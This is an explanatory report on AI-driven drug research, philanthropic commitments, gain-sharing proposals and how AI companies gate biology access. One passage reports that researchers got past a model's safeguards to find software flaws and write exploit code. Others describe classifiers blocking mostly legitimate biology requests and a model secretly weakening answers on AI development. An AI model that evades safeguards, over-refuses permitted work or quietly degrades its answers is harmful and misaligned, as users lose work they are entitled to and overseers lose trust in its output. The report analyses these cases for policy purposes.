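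The grant is part of the foundation's $25 billion commitment, which OpenAI says will go to curing diseases and "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with AI. OpenAI hasn't said how much each will get. The foundation can afford the commitment on paper. Its shares and rights to shares in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It would have to sell about 15% of them at that valuation to raise $25 billion, and selling shares in a private company takes time.

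The foundation has spent little of the money so far. In 2025 it gave away about $41 million, nearly all of it to community groups rather than medical research. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which relayed figures from The New York Times. That $1 billion is equal to 4% of the $25 billion, and some of it doesn't count towards that total. In October, for example, the foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits for purposes such as community services, the arts and local journalism, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

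Its three largest announced health programmes total about $325 million: the hepatitis C grant, $100 million for Alzheimer's research (reported by crypto.news), and more than $125 million for scientific data that any researcher can use. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) explains that some of the data money will go to collecting records that companies normally keep secret about failed drug programmes, including correspondence with the FDA. That project received only $500,000, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*, but could save later researchers from repeating expensive mistakes.

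Open data makes discovery cheaper for everyone, including companies that patent what they find and charge as much as they can. Some data also becomes open only after a delay. In a separate $1.8 billion project led by the nonprofit Biohub, companies that help pay for the data can use it before the public gets it, according to CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*.

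In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would start its own early research on drugs for "neglected" diseases. In global health that word usually refers to diseases of poor countries, such as sleeping sickness, but Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told WTOP (2026) that he meant diseases whose treatments would be less profitable. The programmes Anthropic has since named include work on rare childhood muscular dystrophies, according to its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026).

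AI is well suited to finding candidate treatments for rare diseases, because no company could pay experts to study thousands of these diseases one by one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic claims that Claude analysed 100 rare genetic diseases in under an hour and picked out 32 for further computer screening.

Someone still has to pay for the trials. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that Anthropic would stay out of clinical trials for now, partly for competitive reasons, according to Al Bayan's *أنثروبيك" تنشئ مختبر تجارب بيولوجية لتطوير أدوية بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. In the Eli Lilly model, human trials make up nearly 80% of the cost of taking one drug from discovery to launch. Mithril hopes to start human trials in late 2028, so Anthropic will have to change its policy or find a partner to pay by then. It chose these diseases because drugmakers saw little profit in them, which will make a partner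 harder to find. A partner might agree to pay if it could charge a very high price, as Novartis did in 2019 when it launched a gene therapy for a rare muscle-wasting disease at $2.1 million. But then insurers might ration the treatment, as they did with sofosbuvir.

Anthropic also offers grants to researchers who study rare genetic diseases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) reports that each researcher receives $50,000 in credits to use Claude over six months. At Anthropic's average cost of serving customers in early 2026, the compute for each grant costs the company only about $7,000, although it could have sold that compute for $50,000. The credits can pay for analysis but not for a laboratory or a trial.

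Both companies have something to gain from this work besides its results. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* (2026) reports that a person familiar with Anthropic's plans told Reuters the company wants to make progress on neglected diseases before its staff and the public lose faith that AI is worth the loss of jobs, and possibly lives, that it may cause. This motive means the programmes could shrink if the company's priorities changed, though it doesn't make them less useful to patients.

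### Proposals for sharing the gains

#### Prizes and purchase commitments

A government could pay the discoverer a prize and let any manufacturer make the drug. For the imaginary cancer drug, the prize would have to be about $100 billion to match what the patent would earn if no rival appeared. Manufacturing the drug for every patient would then cost about $2 billion a year, compared with the $27 billion insurers would have spent. But if a rival drug was going to appear soon after launch, the patent would have been worth only $32 billion, so the government would have overpaid by nearly $70 billion. AI makes such rivals more likely and the right prize harder to estimate.

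An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a treatment at a set price, but only if someone develops it. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia. By 2020, programmes in poor countries had vaccinated more than 150 million children. But before the commitment, companies were already selling one such vaccine in rich countries and had better ones close to approval. The commitment therefore shows that this method can get a known product to poor countries, but it is much weaker evidence that the method can lead companies to develop a cure for a disease nobody understands.

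#### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In their example, a company owes nothing until its annual profit passes 0.1% of world output. It then gives 1% of the profit between that level and 1% of world output, 20% of the profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%.

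World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the first threshold is $120 billion and the second $1.2 trillion. A company with a profit of $500 billion would owe about $4 billion, and one with a profit of $2 trillion about $171 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI both had operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, so they would owe nothing now. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign early, while such profits look unlikely and the expected cost of the promise is low.

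It would be hard to make a company keep the promise. A company earning more than 1% of world output might be more powerful than most of the governments whose courts would have to enforce it. The company could also stay below the threshold by spending its income on ever larger models, and the leading labs already spend theirs this way.

#### Public ownership

A government could own part of the AI companies and share the returns with its citizens. Buying 10% of Anthropic at its offer price would have cost about $150 billion. Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed a way to avoid that cost. Large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, which would go into a fund for all American adults. For Anthropic, that would be about $37.5 billion in shares in the first year, at the expense of its other shareholders.

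A government that owned shares in an AI company would lose money whenever it forced the company to slow down, so it might become a worse regulator. A national fund would also benefit only that nation's citizens, while many patients who can't afford new drugs live in other countries.

#### Patent pools

A patent pool collects licences from several owners and offers them to manufacturers on standard terms. The Medicines Patent Pool, which the UN-backed health agency Unitaid founded in 2010, does this for poorer countries. In 2015 Bristol Myers Squibb gave it a royalty-free licence covering 112 countries for daclatasvir, a hepatitis C drug that doctors often combine with sofosbuvir. A pool is the cheapest of these proposals because it needs only staff to negotiate licences and check quality. It would suit an AI lab that wanted goodwill more than royalties.

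Joining is voluntary, however, and companies tend to stay out when they expect to make a lot of money. In 2020 the World Health Organization set up a pool for COVID-19 technology, and none of the leading vaccine makers joined. World trade rules let a government override a patent if a company won't license it on reasonable terms, and Malaysia did this with sofosbuvir in 2017. Overriding a patent gives local manufacturers the right to make a drug, but not necessarily the know-how. Know-how matters little for a simple pill, which a competent chemist can copy, but much more for antibodies and engineered cells, which AI is now helping to design.

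## Who should be allowed to use AI that can do advanced science?

Knowledge that helps a scientist design a medicine can also help someone cause harm. AI companies have responded by releasing public models that refuse to help with most professional biology, while offering less restricted versions to scientists they have vetted. Access is a question of power as well as safety, because whoever does the vetting has a say in who can do the most advanced research.

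### Why safeguards block honest research

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of research that could look dangerous. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that intervene when a question or answer looks dangerous. Serious misuse is rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are legitimate. Suppose that 100 in every million biology requests come from people planning harm, and that a classifier blocks 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It will block 95 dangerous requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones. If the company then cuts false alarms by 85%, the classifier will still block about 3,000 legitimate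 requests, or 97% of everything it blocks.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately redirected almost all biology questions to a weaker model from its Opus family. The alternative was to delay Fable for weeks or months while it improved the classifier that flags such questions. AI researchers quickly complained, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut the number of redirected biology requests by about 85% in its own tests. This mainly helped people asking about symptoms, test results or schoolwork, and doctors with clinical questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still redirected, and Anthropic admitted that Fable wasn't yet usable for drug development.

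It is hard to say how much harm these safeguards prevent. Hindustan Times reports that in a February 2026 paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, novices with language models did about four times as well on computer-based tasks in dual-use biology as novices with only the internet. But in a randomised trial of novices doing real laboratory work, AI models from mid-2025 gave no clear advantage, though newer models might. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else, but it is judging its own product, and it has not published any outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks of a later model, Mythos 5.1.

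Better classifiers can't fully prevent misuse, because an honest scientist and a malicious one can type exactly the same request. To tell them apart, a company has to know who is asking.

### Vetted scientists and everyone else

Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to only a few partners who defend computer systems. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced an access programme for life scientists, which the company developed with the US government. At that point, the first participants had enrolled, but only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By late November, life scientists could apply to use its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

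Anthropic's own researchers didn't have to wait. They used Mythos 5.1 to design binders for 12 target proteins, and nearly half of the designs bound, compared with 35% for Mythos Preview on a different set of targets. Anthropic also develops drugs, so it controls access to a tool its competitors need.

How much a scientist loses without Mythos depends on the work. On a test of computer-based research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards barely lowered performance there. In protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%, but Anthropic had switched off Opus's safeguards for the test. The access programme also covers Opus with looser safeguards, so a vetted biologist could get most of the benefit from Opus alone, while an unvetted one might get much less.

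In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for the life sciences. In May it started the Rosalind Biodefense programme, which sponsors vetted developers of pandemic preparedness tools and gives government partners access. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI and two research partners reported in October that about 2,000 agents using GPT-Rosalind had analysed data from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, looking for clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's.

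Access depends mainly on an applicant's profession and employer. The companies decide who gets it, though the US government is a partner in Anthropic's programme for life scientists. In its September announcement, Anthropic mentions no way to appeal a rejection. Anthropic also offers scientists a discounted plan, but only the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution can sign up, and they can then add the rest of their team. When Anthropic announced this plan, it still limited biologists and chemists to Opus.

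Vetting keeps out many dangerous people, but companies still have to monitor the users they approve, because a respectable employer doesn't guarantee good intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, which may put off drugmakers with secrets to protect. It is introducing a system that would let customers store the data themselves.

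Researchers outside wealthy institutions have said little publicly about these biology programmes, which are new and started with American organisations, but they have described a shortage of computing power. In 2025 Nicolás Wolovick, who runs a computing centre with ageing chips at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told The New York Times, "We are losing." The newspaper also reported that staff at Qhala, a Kenyan startup, did much of their work while Americans were asleep, because their connection to rented computers overseas was faster then. Oxford University researchers had found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

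A malaria researcher in Kenya who wanted to use Mythos would need Anthropic's approval, money for compute, and a laboratory to test the results. Opening the access programme to the whole world would solve only the approval problem.

### The June 2026 restriction

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, probably because US export law has long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of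 export controls.

The order was a response to a cybersecurity problem, not a biological one. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download. If so, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had a reason to favor this result because it wanted its models back on sale, but other people could repeat the test.

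Anthropic has since proposed scoring such bypasses by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find them. Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. But officials could not have known this for certain on the first day, and a short pause while they checked would have been reasonable.

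The order was hard to challenge because the government explained so little. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* notes that Anthropic had clashed with the White House throughout the year. There is no evidence that these clashes motivated the order, but outsiders could not rule that out without published reasons.

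Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it interrupts ordinary programming more often. A US government testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, warn them quickly about serious bypasses, and supply compute for government testing. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline, but Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos.

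The White House also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to only a few government-approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). Altman said that thorough safety testing was reasonable but that he disliked "the government picking the customers" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic went further and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

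### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government took a different approach and announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use advanced AI to try to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will be an independent nonprofit with its own scientific advisory committee, and will work with the agencies responsible for public health, animal health and defence research.

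The UK government is providing £100 million for an AI biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in compute and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British biology AI company, will also work with the laboratory. Another £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

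The companies' contributions are worth less than £200 million in cash. Anthropic would spend about £15 million to provide £100 million of credits, based on its average cost of serving customers in early 2026, although it might otherwise have sold the compute. The laboratory can't spend credits on staff or equipment, so the government's money will have to cover most of those costs. Credits also tie the laboratory to particular companies' models, and those companies could later restrict access.

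Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes the laboratory as part of Britain's attempt to be an "honest broker" in AI. But the British government has close ties to AI companies. Matt Clifford, who praised the project on Anthropic's behalf, previously advised the prime minister on AI. The government needs people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work, or hope to work, for the companies that make the models.

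The laboratory won't settle who can use these models for cancer or Alzheimer's research, because its work is limited to biosecurity. It does give some scientists outside the AI companies access to the most capable models for public purposes. Other countries would benefit if the laboratory shared its vaccines and early warnings, but the government hasn't said on what terms it would share them.

### Four ways to control access

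#### Company discretion

Leaving these decisions to the company is the fastest of the four approaches, because the company knows its own model well and can change a safeguard within days. But it also leaves one business to weigh public safety against its own sales. Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI without telling the affected users. It estimated that this would involve about 0.03% of traffic. It later made the limits visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". A biologist who unknowingly got a deliberately weakened answer could waste months on a bad experiment.

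Letting companies decide who gets access also concentrates research power in a few businesses, some of which compete with the scientists they vet. Researchers in poorer countries have to rely on those companies' goodwill, because nobody has a legal right to use a private company's model.

#### Government licences

Governments already license some dangerous research. A 2002 American law requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs to register, and their staff to pass an FBI background check. The rules are public, and someone who fails the check can appeal. A similar system for AI could license biologists to use any company's model, or license the models themselves. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he favoured an agency to license the most capable models.

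Independent regulators could be more impartial than companies, if they had the expertise to judge the models. They would probably be slower, and large companies would cope with the paperwork better than small ones. Licensing would give the government great power over companies, so public criteria and appeals are very important. For poorer countries, an American licensing system might be little better than company discretion, because officials in Washington would decide what a scientist in Nairobi could use. Countries could agree to accept each other's licences, but they would first have to trust each other's checks.

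#### Public research computing

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories in one platform, where AI agents can test hypotheses and automate research. The department aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

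A public platform can support research with no obvious customer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a market in which AI agents trade for laboratory time and data may neglect research whose benefits everyone shares, unless governments design it to prevent this. The national laboratories have long vetted people for sensitive work, so the platform could be fairly safe. It could also be quick to use, since the computers already exist, but scientists would still have to compete for time on them.

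The mission would make research less dependent on AI companies' priorities, although it needs their models. It would also strengthen the American state. The Department of Energy maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and the order lists national security among the mission's purposes. Foreign scientists may get access through joint projects, but the platform is meant to help the United States rather than the poorer countries where many neglected diseases are common.

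#### An international laboratory

Twelve European countries founded CERN in the 1950s to share the cost of machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Members contribute according to their national income. Several groups have proposed a similar laboratory for AI, with different aims. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a secure international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European-led "CERN for AI", mainly to develop trustworthy AI and reduce Europe's dependence on American companies.

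CERN is an awkward example to follow for research that could also be used to cause harm, because its founding convention requires it to make its results public. An AI laboratory that made its models public would help people everywhere, including those planning harm. A closed laboratory could be safer, but its members would have to trust one another with some of the most valuable technology in the world. It would also concentrate power more than any other approach, especially if nobody else could build advanced models. How members voted and who could inspect the work would therefore matter a great deal.

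An international laboratory would be the slowest of the four to set up, because governments would have to agree on a treaty, a site and a budget. The Centre for Future Generations estimated that its version would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Per year, that is roughly an eighth of the about $105 billion Anthropic has committed to spend annually through 2030, so the laboratory might struggle to keep up with private companies.

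An international AI laboratory could do the most for poorer countries, if its founders gave them a real share in running it. India and Pakistan are both associate members of CERN. SESAME, an X-ray research centre in Jordan modelled on CERN, includes Iran, Israel and the Palestinian Authority among its members, so political enemies can sometimes share a laboratory. But SESAME's members might be less willing to cooperate if it offered a decisive military advantage.

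### Would the leader stay ahead?

Some people think whoever automates research first will gain a lasting advantage. A country that could run millions of AI scientists might develop better medicines and weapons, sell the medicines, and spend the income on more compute and better AI. In his 2024 essay, Amodei argued that a group of democracies should try to lead in powerful AI, use it to gain military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that cooperated. This is an argument for keeping the best models away from rivals, and people outside the group have much less reason to welcome it.

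The usual reply is that everyone else soon catches up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. Developers can learn from published research and one another's products, or use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. According to IBTimes UK, investors warned during the June restriction that holding back American models gave Chinese developers time to close the gap.

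A lead of a few months could matter much more if research sped up. At Amodei's predicted tenfold pace, the leader would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in three months. Followers would also have more trouble copying an unreleased model, like the one behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Anthropic has made distillation harder with Fable 5.1, for example by preventing new developer accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping Claude's previous reasoning.

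An equally good model wouldn't make up for a lack of compute either. A university that could run only ten agents at the same speed would need about ten years to match the work that OpenAI's 10,000 agents did on the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. Open models would let many more groups do advanced science, but few of them could do a lot of it. A small group might need only a few agents to cause serious harm, however.

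If open models do catch up within months, restricting access to the best models mostly gives defenders time, which they could use to prepare vaccines and strengthen controls that don't depend on which model someone used. One such control is to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have signed an open letter urging the US government to require this, but as of early November Congress had not passed the necessary law, according to Hindustan Times.
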